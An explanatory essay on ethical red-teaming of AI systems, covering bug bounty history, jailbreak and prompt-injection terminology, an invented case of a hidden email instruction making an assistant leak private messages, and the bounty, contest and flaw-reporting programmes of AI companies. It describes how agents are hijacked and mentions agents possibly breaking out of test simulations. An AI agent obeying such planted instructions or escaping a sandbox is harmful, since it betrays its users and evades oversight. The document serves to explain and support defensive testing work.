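# Ethical red-teaming of AI systems: why researchers look for flaws, how bug bounties work, and who benefits

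## Who tests AI systems for flaws, and how a report travels

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave so that the people responsible for it can fix the weakness. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, employ people to do this before a release. Many also pay outsiders who find flaws after the release. Testers who work in good faith are often called "ethical hackers", and the usual justification for their work is that it protects the public by finding flaws before malicious people do.

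*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for teams that break into their own employer's systems.

Paying outsiders to find software flaws goes back to October 1995, when Netscape offered $1,000 for any "severe" security flaw in a test version of its Navigator web browser, and company merchandise for lesser ones. Netscape would judge which flaws were severe, according to the Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, puts the initial budget at $50,000 and notes that finders who took the money could not make the flaw public. One critic, signing as "Alice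 de 'nonymous", calculated in the mailing-list post *Bugs Bounty??* (1995) that the fifty mugs on offer would cost Netscape about as much as one of its shares.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting screenshots of the chatbot producing things OpenAI had tried to prevent. They did the same with each new model from a large company within hours of its release. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees had no agreed name for what they were doing. Four called it "red teaming", six "prompt engineering", and one "spellcasting".

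### The vocabulary

A *flaw* is any fault in an AI system that could cause harm. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine has a flaw, and so does a hiring tool that marks down women. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone break the system's security, for example by reading another customer's files.

A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained or set it to refuse, as when a user rewords a request for weapon-making instructions until the chatbot supplies them. A *universal jailbreak* works across a whole set of forbidden questions. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent (a model with access to tools such as a browser or an inbox) will process, to make the agent act against its own user. For example, text buried in a web page might steer a shopping agent towards one seller's overpriced kettle,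 and the user, who has done nothing wrong, probably wouldn't notice.

A *penetration test* is a contracted, time-limited attempt to break into a named system with its owner's permission. For example, a bank might hire a security firm to attack its mobile app for two weeks. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes assessors "typically working under specific constraints" who try to defeat a system's security features. Red-teaming is looser and covers much more than security. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* divides it into security testing and content testing, which checks for offensive, biased or unsafe output. A developer's staff who spend a month trying to get an unreleased model to help with fraud are doing content testing.

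A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, say $200 to $20,000 for each one found in a company's chatbot. It is usually part of a *disclosure programme*, a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, with or without pay. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. For example, a researcher who finds a leak in March might report it that week and publish in June.

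### The testers

A "researcher" in this field is anyone who looks for flaws in good faith, with or without a degree or a salary. In practice, researchers differ in who employs them, what permission they have and who pays for their work.

| Tester | Employer | Permission | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red-teamers | The AI company | Comes with the job | Salary |
| Penetration testers | A security firm | A contract naming systems and dates | Fee |
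| Bounty researchers | Usually none for this work | The programme's published rules | Per valid finding |
| Academics and journalists | A university or newsroom | Often nothing in writing | Salary or grant, not from the company |
| Hobbyists | None | An ordinary user's account | None |
| Crowd workers | Often a data-work vendor | Task instructions | By the task or hour |

These groups overlap. Many bounty researchers have day jobs in security, and companies also invite outside experts for single projects. OpenAI brought in more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies repay such experts with prestige, job opportunities and credits for using the company's models, not with money. Staff have job security and inside knowledge, but they may be unable to turn down an assignment, and a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from raising a concern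 in public. Some testing uses cheaper or unpaid labor. Anthropic's researchers once enlisted several hundred untrained crowd workers and told them to "make the AI behave badly", and over 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

Outsiders know much less about testing inside companies, which is often confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on 22 interviews because researchers can rarely observe this work directly. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on 17 interviews in China and finds a similar mix there of internal staff, outsourced testers, independent firms and university researchers.

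### Why AI is not like ordinary software

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed included a penetration tester and several professors, but also an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. That range would be unusual in ordinary security research, where finding a flaw usually requires technical knowledge that takes years to build. A language model takes in and returns plain sentences, so anyone who can read and write can attack it and see whether the attack worked.

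A model's output also varies from run to run, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one day and a full answer the next. NVIDIA's testers hold that a single failure proves the failure is possible, which is fair, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Passing a fixed set of test questions also proves little, because a developer can patch a model against exactly those questions.

People can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for software flaws, defines a vulnerability by the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw in nearly the same words, but widens the policy to cover safety and other undesirable effects. This brings in more contested questions. People disagree far more about whether a chatbot should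 write a crude joke or explain how a historical poison worked than about whether strangers should be able to read your mail, and the answer for a chatbot depends on what its maker has decided to allow. Gillespie and colleagues compare this to the early years of social media, when engineers decided by gut feeling which posts were harmful and underestimated harms to people unlike themselves. A researcher can therefore describe an AI system's behaviour accurately and still be told that the company intended it.

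### One report, from discovery to publication

In an invented case, Petra, who looks for bug bounties in the evenings, is trying out an AI email assistant that summarises an inbox and drafts and sends replies. She finds that hidden instructions in an incoming email can lead the assistant to copy part of another, private message into its reply. This flaw is a vulnerability, and the technique that exploits it is called prompt injection.

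At *discovery*, Petra decides what to test and how far to go. She sends the emails between two accounts of her own, gets the leak in 3 of 20 tries, and stops. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, advises companies to limit testers to the minimum needed to confirm a weakness. If Petra had tested a stranger's inbox, she would now have that person's mail. She should also have checked the programme's *scope*, the list of systems and kinds of flaw it accepts, and whether it offers *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules.

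Next Petra has to *report* the flaw, and it can be hard to find where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that repairing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, yet most forms ask only for the model's name. If the assistant runs on another company's model, both firms may need to know about the flaw. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so Petra may have to fill in two different forms.

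In *triage*, the company's staff or a bounty platform such as HackerOne check a report for validity, severity and duplication. CISA suggests acknowledging a report within two or three business days. Suppose the person on duty tries Petra's email five times. If each try independently has a 15% chance of working, all five will fail with probability 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so a valid report has close to an even chance of being rejected. Twenty tries would reduce that risk to about 4%, but a busy triager may not make that many. The workload can be heavy enough that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) describes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. If somebody else has already reported the same leak, Petra will probably get nothing, since companies rarely pay for duplicates.

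The company also sets the *severity rating*. It weighs what an attacker could get, from how many people, and with how much effort. NVIDIA's testers, for instance, worry more about a failure that takes one sentence than one that takes a long, elaborate conversation. Petra thinks "any private message, any user" is critical, while the company thinks 3 in 20 is moderate. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, found that communication problems, including slow replies and disputes over grading, were the most serious difficulty bounty researchers face. It does not help that the company grading the report also pays the bounty, as Netscape did.

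The *reward* depends on the rating and is usually set by a published table, though an unusual flaw may not fit any row. Petra is annoyed to get $1,500. Wachs puts the median reward for a "critical" bug on HackerOne in 2021 at around $3,000. Top prizes are much larger. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings.

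*Repair* is the job of the company's engineers. In ordinary software, they might correct a few lines of code. Here they can retrain the model, filter incoming email, or require the user to click before the assistant sends anything. Only the last closes off this route whatever the hidden text contains, and it makes the product less convenient. CISA sensibly recommends letting the researcher check the fix, but even after a hundred clean runs in a row, the attack could still succeed nearly 3% of the time. That would be enough for an attacker who can send a million emails, and the attacker can also reword the email.

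*Publication* is in principle a joint decision. Petra wants it because a public credit helps her find work. The company may prefer silence, and Wachs notes that it can often refuse. Other people may find the same weakness while Petra waits, and CISA warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. The company also faces less outside pressure to publish than makers of older software, who have to tell customers about a patch if customers must install it themselves. A company that runs its assistant on its own servers can fix it overnight without telling anyone. This secrecy hurts the makers and users of other email assistants, which may well have the same weakness. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

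### Whom the work serves

The economic case that Petra protected the public starts from what Wachs calls externalities. A security failure harms people and firms beyond the company that made the mistake, so the company will tend to spend too little on preventing it. Email users cannot inspect the assistant themselves, so someone has to do it for them. On one view of ethical hacking, this makes outside testing a public service that deserves protection and support even when no company asked for it.

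Others would find that description of Petra's evening too grand, since she likes puzzles and wanted the money. In their view, those motives are enough, because the leak gets fixed whatever her reasons, and a well-run bounty doesn't have to rely on researchers' sense of duty.

The third view is roughly Alice de 'nonymous's. On this view, the company got skilled work for $1,500, paid only because the work succeeded, graded it by the company's own rules and kept the result quiet. The company can also advertise the product as tested by independent experts. Gillespie and colleagues record the worry that red-teaming is partly "security theater", a performance that reassures the public while companies rush out harmful products.

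These views differ in values, but much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether Petra would have looked without the bounty, whether a bigger one would have led to a better finding, and whether a criminal would ever have found the leak. It also matters who may test and publish without the company's approval, and whether people like Petra will still be needed once AI systems can find the bugs and write the reports.

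## How AI companies organise bounties and flaw reporting

A large AI company usually runs several reporting programmes, and a finding that earns thousands of dollars in one can earn nothing in another. OpenAI has three bounties, which cover ordinary security flaws, harmful behaviour by its products, and jailbreaks that get its models to give dangerous biological information. It takes most other complaints about its models through a form and doesn't pay for them. For each programme, the company decides which flaws qualify, who may take part, how much a finding earns and when the finder may talk about it.

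### Security bounties

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. It invited "technology enthusiasts" as well as professionals and offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, with a maximum of $20,000. Pringle (2023) reported that OpenAI accepted 14 flaws almost immediately, with an average payout of $1,287.50. Each report received an initial rating on Bugcrowd's standard severity scale. OpenAI could change the rating at its "sole discretion" but promised to explain any downgrade. Participants had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI approved publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

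OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. By spring 2026 it had paid 417 security rewards, and DIGIT put the recent average at $590.95, less than half the 2023 figure. The average may have fallen because the first people to examine a new product tend to find the serious flaws and later reports are more often about minor ones, rather than because OpenAI became less generous. For researchers deciding whether to take part, the average is probably a better guide than the maximum.

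OpenAI's November 2026 bounty schedule mostly helps people with ordinary findings. The base reward for exceptional flaws is still $100,000, but Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. OpenAI pays bonuses for reports with a reliable demonstration, for loyalty (in five tiers) and for testing newly launched features during short campaigns. These bonuses can raise the $100,000 reward to a maximum of $172,000. OpenAI is also topping up bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the change.

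Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its security bounty on HackerOne. Under the rules of May 2026, it pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws that share an underlying cause. A report that leads only to a documentation update can earn $100. The finder needs written confirmation before telling anyone else. Anthropic treats a preview or beta feature as "non-core" for its first month, whereas OpenAI now sets aside bonus money for new features. In May 2026, Anthropic also closed its separate disclosure programme and sent everyone to the bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026).

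Other companies reserve their best terms for researchers they already know. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary behind the Copilot coding assistant, pays invited researchers $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for a medium one, $20,000 for a high one and at least $30,000 for a critical one. That minimum for a critical flaw equals OpenAI's usual maximum. To qualify, a researcher must first submit one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low, all paid at the public rates (GitHub, 2026).

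Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026). That averages about $35,600 each, but the total isn't limited to AI products, and a few people may well have received much of it. Google has a reward programme specifically for AI. Longpre and colleagues found that it accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack, while complaints about a model's content go elsewhere.

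Companies also hire outside firms to test their systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced an internal "security sprint" with one such firm, Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. They will work alongside OpenAI's teams, which bounty researchers don't normally get to do.

### Safety bounties

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty for flaws that can hurt people without breaking a system's security in the usual sense. It mainly concerns agents. Researchers can report hidden text that hijacks someone else's agent, an agent that carries out forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, or any other agent behaviour with "plausible and material harm". The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans. Researchers apply to take part. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the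 reports together and can move them between the two bounties.

To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a prompt injection has to work at least 50% of the time. Petra's attack on the email assistant worked in 3 of 20 tries, so her report would not have qualified if the assistant had been OpenAI's. The threshold is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who sends Petra's email to 10,000 people and succeeds with 15% of them gets private messages from 1,500. But it makes triage easier. If an attack works half the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once, compared with about 56% for Petra's.

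The pay is much lower than for security flaws. The maximum is $7,500, SecurityWeek reports, and to get it a researcher must show a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to fix or limit it. The first rewards averaged $500, according to DIGIT. The November increase was for the security bounty. So a researcher might earn $30,000 for finding a coding mistake on a server that exposes a customer's files, but $7,500 for finding that a hidden sentence in a web page gets an agent to hand over the same files, even though the harm to the customer is the same. One likely reason for the gap is that engineers can usually fix the server permanently, but may only be able to make the hidden sentence work less often.

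### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

OpenAI's older bounty rules did not pay for things like getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. OpenAI explained that such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Anthropic's security bounty also excludes them because it is meant for flaws in infrastructure and code.

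Another reason is that jailbreaks are common. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios there was broad recognition that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent" (*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024). A company that paid for every jailbreak would repeatedly pay to learn that its model can be jailbroken. It would also have to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks were the same flaw, which is hard when neither can be traced to a line of code.

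Many jailbreaks also do little harm. OpenAI gives the examples of a model that uses rude language or repeats information anyone could find with a search engine. Fixes can make a model more expensive to run and less helpful, which few customers would accept to prevent such minor problems. Anthropic's main defence against dangerous jailbreaks is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic reports that the first version increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions.

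These are decent reasons for not paying for crude jokes. The argument about discrete bugs is weaker, because it applies equally to prompt injection, for which OpenAI does pay bounties. Companies seem to pay when the possible harm is serious and a triager can check the result against a clear criterion. Many jailbreaks fall between crude jokes and serious harm. For example, getting a chatbot to write convincing messages for romance scams is worse than getting it to be rude, but much less serious than getting it to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI says it may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and has a specific remedy, but it decides case by case, so researchers can't count on being paid.

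### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

For the worst cases, both companies run private programmes. They look for universal jailbreaks, mostly ones that would help someone cause harm with biology.

Anthropic began offering bounties of up to $15,000 in August 2024, by invitation only. In an early round, it gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on that round. In 2025 Anthropic ran another round on unreleased classifiers to find any flaws before customers depended on the classifiers. It later reported that its bounty testing had produced one universal jailbreak.

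Someone whose jailbreak usually works can still win nothing if the bounty requires it to work on every question. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on any one question and the questions are independent. It will then work on all five questions in a five-question test about 33% of the time, and on all ten in a ten-question test only about 11% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real questions on related topics aren't independent.

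In April 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for a single prompt that could get its GPT-5.5 model to answer all five of a set of questions, from a fresh chat, without triggering automatic moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed, with smaller awards for partial success at the company's discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

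Anthropic's current equivalent also takes applications at any time. As of May 2026, it pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers on. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric, so participants have little basis for disputing a lower score than they expected.

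Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has strict secrecy rules. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without permission they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may keep, use and publish what they submit indefinitely. Secrecy makes sense for a list of dangerous biology questions, but less so for a repaired jailbreak, which might still work on a competitor's model. In its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

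In July 2026 Anthropic added a channel on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, but announced no reward. It also published a draft severity scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with scores for how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it.

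Anthropic illustrates the first point with a hypothetical jailbroken model that identifies Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when the flaw was new, that jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak adds nothing and scores 0. Oddly, the last point means that a researcher who publishes a jailbreak makes it officially more severe, because it gets the full score for discoverability once it is public and none while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

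Anthropic may raise a score above the calculated level but may not lower it, which gives researchers some protection that OpenAI's old bounty rules did not. Other companies may also adopt the draft. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared version because the industry has no consistent way to rate jailbreaks. A researcher who reports the same jailbreak to two companies could currently get two unrelated ratings.

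### Contests

In a contest, the organiser sets the prize money in advance and participants compete for it over a fixed period. The best known is the Arena, an online platform run by Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest competition so far, which offered $300,000 for successful prompt injections. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. New scenarios came out each week until November 2.

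The sponsors of a competition with a fixed prize pool know beforehand how much they will pay out. A $300,000 pool stays the same whether participants break the agents ten times or ten thousand, while in a bounty, twice as many valid findings cost roughly twice as much. Participants in the competition don't know what they will earn, because a good attack can earn nothing if other people have better ones.

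Anyone can join Gray Swan's public Arena, where the models have their usual safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with the safeguards removed. It vets the participants in these private arenas and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. All tests take place in simulated environments, so an agent that is manipulated doesn't send real emails or spend real money.

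The Arena's rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent. If a participant ignores an agent while it misbehaves, Gray Swan bars them from that competition and later ones. The company also checks whether an agent has found an unknown vulnerability and broken out of the simulation.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In the first Arena, in September 2024, participants only had to get a chatbot to say something it shouldn't. They broke some open models from Chinese companies in minutes, and usually broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Now a participant may have to plant text on an imitation website and work out how an agent will come across it, which takes considerably more technical skill.

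The account is plausible, though Fredrikson's evidence for it is thin. The Arena's community on the chat service Discord reached about 15,000 people and has not shrunk since, but people can remain members without testing anything. Fredrikson also says that keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work, and that a student from a non-technical field could still become competent fairly quickly. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan can invite the best performers to work on testing for its customers.

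### Bias bounties

Security programmes are of little use to someone who notices that a system treats one group of people worse than another. Such treatment can do serious harm without any security breach. The city of Rotterdam used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud, and it singled out young single mothers with limited Dutch for investigation. Some of them wrongly had their benefits cut.

Twitter held the first bias bounty in 2021. Users had complained the year before that its photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and Twitter had confirmed problems and partly withdrawn the tool. For the bounty, it gave outsiders the model, the code and one week to find further harms. Four judges graded the entries with a published scoring system, which gave more points for harms caused by normal photos than for harms that required doctored ones. The first prize was $3,500 of the $7,000 total, and the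 winners included a doctoral student, a company and an anonymous participant.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only four bias bounties besides Twitter's between 2021 and late 2024. All five were time-limited contests run by American organisations. One researcher did the search, in English, so it may have missed some. Among the contests whose total prize pool could be established, the largest pool was the $24,000 that the US Department of Defense offered in 2024 for finding bias in a language model. OpenAI will now pay more than that for one critical security flaw. Twitter, now X, has not held another bias bounty.

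These contests had looser secrecy rules than the jailbreak programmes. Twitter and Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit that ran a $16,000 contest in 2022, let participants publish their findings after a set delay without asking permission. Access to models varied more. Participants in the Department of Defense's contest could query the model but not inspect its internals, while Humane Intelligence, another nonprofit, provided datasets but no models.

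The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised Twitter's contest but pointed out that the users who had first reported the problem received nothing. It also criticised the scoring. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people, as a security team normally would, but this steers participants away from harms to small groups such as trans people. In a bias bounty, those may be the harms that the company's own staff have missed. Twitter also risked little, because the flaws in the cropping tool were already public and the company had already stopped using part of it.

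Bias bounties seem unlikely to become permanent the way security bounties have. A researcher can rarely prove bias with one reproducible answer. They may need hundreds of paired questions that differ only in, say, a name, and statistics to show that the difference in answers isn't due to chance. The judges must then agree that the difference is unfair. Reviewing such a report could take a company's triagers days, and there may be no quick fix.

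### Reporting without pay

Someone whose finding fits no bounty can still report it. OpenAI has had a feedback form for model behaviour, and Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems by email. For confirmed vulnerabilities, OpenAI publishes an entry in the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and credits the finder by name or alias on request. Finders can list that credit on a CV even if they weren't paid.

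iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a December article on a Greek technology site, relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic does not reply to people who point out its mistakes. In July, the researcher and colleagues from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots, and the researcher alleges that a jailbreak still works. This is one person's account, but it concerns the kind of finding for which companies make the fewest promises. In its security bounty, by contrast, Anthropic commits to acknowledging a report within three business days.

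Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that many people who look for AI flaws had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or couldn't tell which one applied. Even fewer knew of coordination centres such as CERT/CC, which can pass a report to several companies. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they compared allowed anonymous reports. Some people give up on reporting and post their jailbreaks on social media.

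Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that they presented in June 2026. The reporter first answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the form then shows only the relevant fields. There are 17 to 30 fields, of which 6 are compulsory. At the end, the reporter can download the report and handle it alone, or send it to several developers, coordination centres and public databases at once, so Petra would not have to fill in a second form.

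The form also addresses a legal risk for testers. A tester who gets a model to produce sexual images of children may in some cases break the law just by keeping or sending the evidence, even with good intentions. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the consultations, which is a good sign, since a shared form is useless if companies ignore the reports. But the form doesn't oblige them to reply, let alone fix or pay for anything. Someone hoping for a bounty would still be wise to check the company's rules first and use its own channel.

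### Where four findings would go

Suppose that over a year Petra finds four flaws: a way to take over another user's account, a prompt injection that leaks private data, a universal jailbreak for biology, and a tendency to give worse career advice to people with foreign names. The table shows what Petra could earn for each if the product were OpenAI's or Anthropic's, based on the latest terms described above.

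| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | Security bounty: up to $30,000 if critical, $172,000 if exceptional and with every bonus | Security bounty, but on the list of exclusions: possibly nothing |
| Prompt injection that leaks data | Safety bounty: up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time | Not mentioned in the security bounty's rules: unclear |
| Universal biology jailbreak | Biology bounty: $50,000, for accepted applicants | Model safety bounty: up to $35,000, for accepted applicants |
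| Biased answers | Feedback form: nothing | Email: nothing |

The account takeover is the most likely to earn Petra a reward from OpenAI, but Anthropic lists account takeovers among the things it does not reward, alongside phishing and attacks that overload a service. Anthropic's wording mentions brute-force attacks on other people's accounts, so the aim may be to stop researchers from attacking real customers, and the company keeps some discretion. A flaw in the login code that Petra demonstrated between two accounts of her own might still qualify, but she should ask Anthropic before spending a month on it.

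Petra should first count how often the prompt injection works. If it works in 11 of 20 tries, she can report it to OpenAI, but if it works in only 3, she should try to make it more reliable, on her own accounts, before she writes anything. Anthropic excludes "model content and responses" from its security bounty, so eligibility there probably depends on whether the company sees the cause as a fault in its code or as a matter of how the model responds. Petra may see no difference between the two. She could also save the technique for a contest like Gray Swan's, if one is open, where she would compete with other entrants.

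OpenAI's highest fixed bounty is for a biology jailbreak. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign an agreement before they can test a jailbreak against the secret questions. Someone whose only experience is bounty work in the evenings may not be accepted. If a jailbreak gets through four of the five questions, OpenAI decides whether to pay anything for it.

The biased career advice could affect more people than the other three combined, and it would probably take her the longest to prove. Neither company has a standing reward for it. She can fill in the form, wait for another bias bounty, or write it up herself and hope a journalist or university takes an interest.

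## The view that outside testing is a public service

In late 2023, outside researchers discovered that an odd request could make OpenAI's widely used GPT-3.5 model produce personal information from its training data, including parts of phone numbers and email addresses. They worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before publishing, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a repost of a WIRED article. The people whose details came out may not have been OpenAI's customers. They couldn't protect themselves by switching to a safer chatbot, and most had no way of knowing that the model contained their details.

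On the public-service view, cases like this show why outside testing deserves protection and thanks. The company has too little reason to look for flaws that hurt strangers, and its own testers can't find them all, but outsiders can find some of the rest. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, makes the fullest case for supporting those outsiders.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

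*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions reputational, legal and commercial constraints that encourage AI companies to release models safely, but these usually make a company bear only part of the harm it causes. Suppose a flaw would do $1 million of harm to strangers and cost the company $100,000 to clean up. If finding it in advance costs $300,000, the company saves money by not looking, although society would be $800,000 better off if it looked. Lawsuits could change that calculation, but someone who gets scam calls because a model leaked their phone number would first have to work out which model leaked it.

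A company may even do too little safety work for the businesses that pay it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Extra safety training would help every agency, but the provider has to negotiate a fee with each one and recovers only part of what the training is worth. Suppose the training costs $1 million and saves ten agencies $150,000 each. If the provider can recover only half of that $1.5 million through higher fees, it loses $250,000 by doing the training.

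In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies instead to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only market participants. Including bystanders would increase the provider's shortfall, because safety would be worth more but nobody would pay more for it.

### Why a company's own testers miss things

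Longpre (2025), in a talk with the same title as the paper, called the companies' internal testing teams "phenomenal" but worried that they have too much to cover. He estimated that about a billion people were using these systems, in dozens of languages, and doubted that the teams had a fluent speaker of each.

Rare flaws are also hard for a small team to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, a team that runs 100,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A billion users with one conversation each would encounter it about a thousand times. Most of them wouldn't recognise the advice as dangerous, but a doctor would. Longpre hopes to hear from doctors and lawyers as well as hackers.

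The company's plans also affect what its staff look for. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible, and that competition leaves testers less time to attack it. Short tests are most likely to miss slow harms. A four-week test, for example, can't show a user becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot over six months. The paper concludes that self-testing is "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety. That may be true of self-testing alone, but it doesn't follow that any particular outsider would do better.

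*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that commercial pressure can make failure "unthinkable or at least unspeakable" inside a company. It also reports that government testing bodies in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. This is decent evidence that outside testing helps, but companies gave these bodies access before launch, which they would not do for Petra.

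Cohen and Sherrets report in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that participants at a workshop on AI testing said outsiders often find what developers close to a system miss. HackerOne's business depends on outside testers, so it has a financial interest in this view. The GPT-3.5 leak is better evidence of the value of independent researchers, though it is only one case.

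### What happens to outsiders' findings

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* has 34 authors, including security specialists, lawyers and social scientists, with ties to Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, among others. The paper found that flaw reporting in AI lagged far behind flaw reporting in software security. In his talk, Longpre said that people who don't post a flaw on social media tend to email a single company or tell nobody.

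Some also have legal worries. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could cover a lot of ordinary testing. If Petra wrote a short script to submit her twenty test emails and record the replies, she might break the rules without hurting anyone.

In a later survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found much the same gaps. Ninety-six had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% of the 264 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. A researcher who found a flaw in a model from one of the remaining companies would have to guess whether the company wanted to hear about it.

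Reporting a flaw to one company is often not enough, because many AI flaws are *transferable*, meaning that an attack that works on one company's model also works on others. Longpre gives the example of a universal jailbreak that affects two generations of Meta's Llama models as well as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the finder tells only OpenAI, users of the other models remain exposed. Appel told Stanford HAI, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), that flaws can carry over between systems with similar training data or designs.

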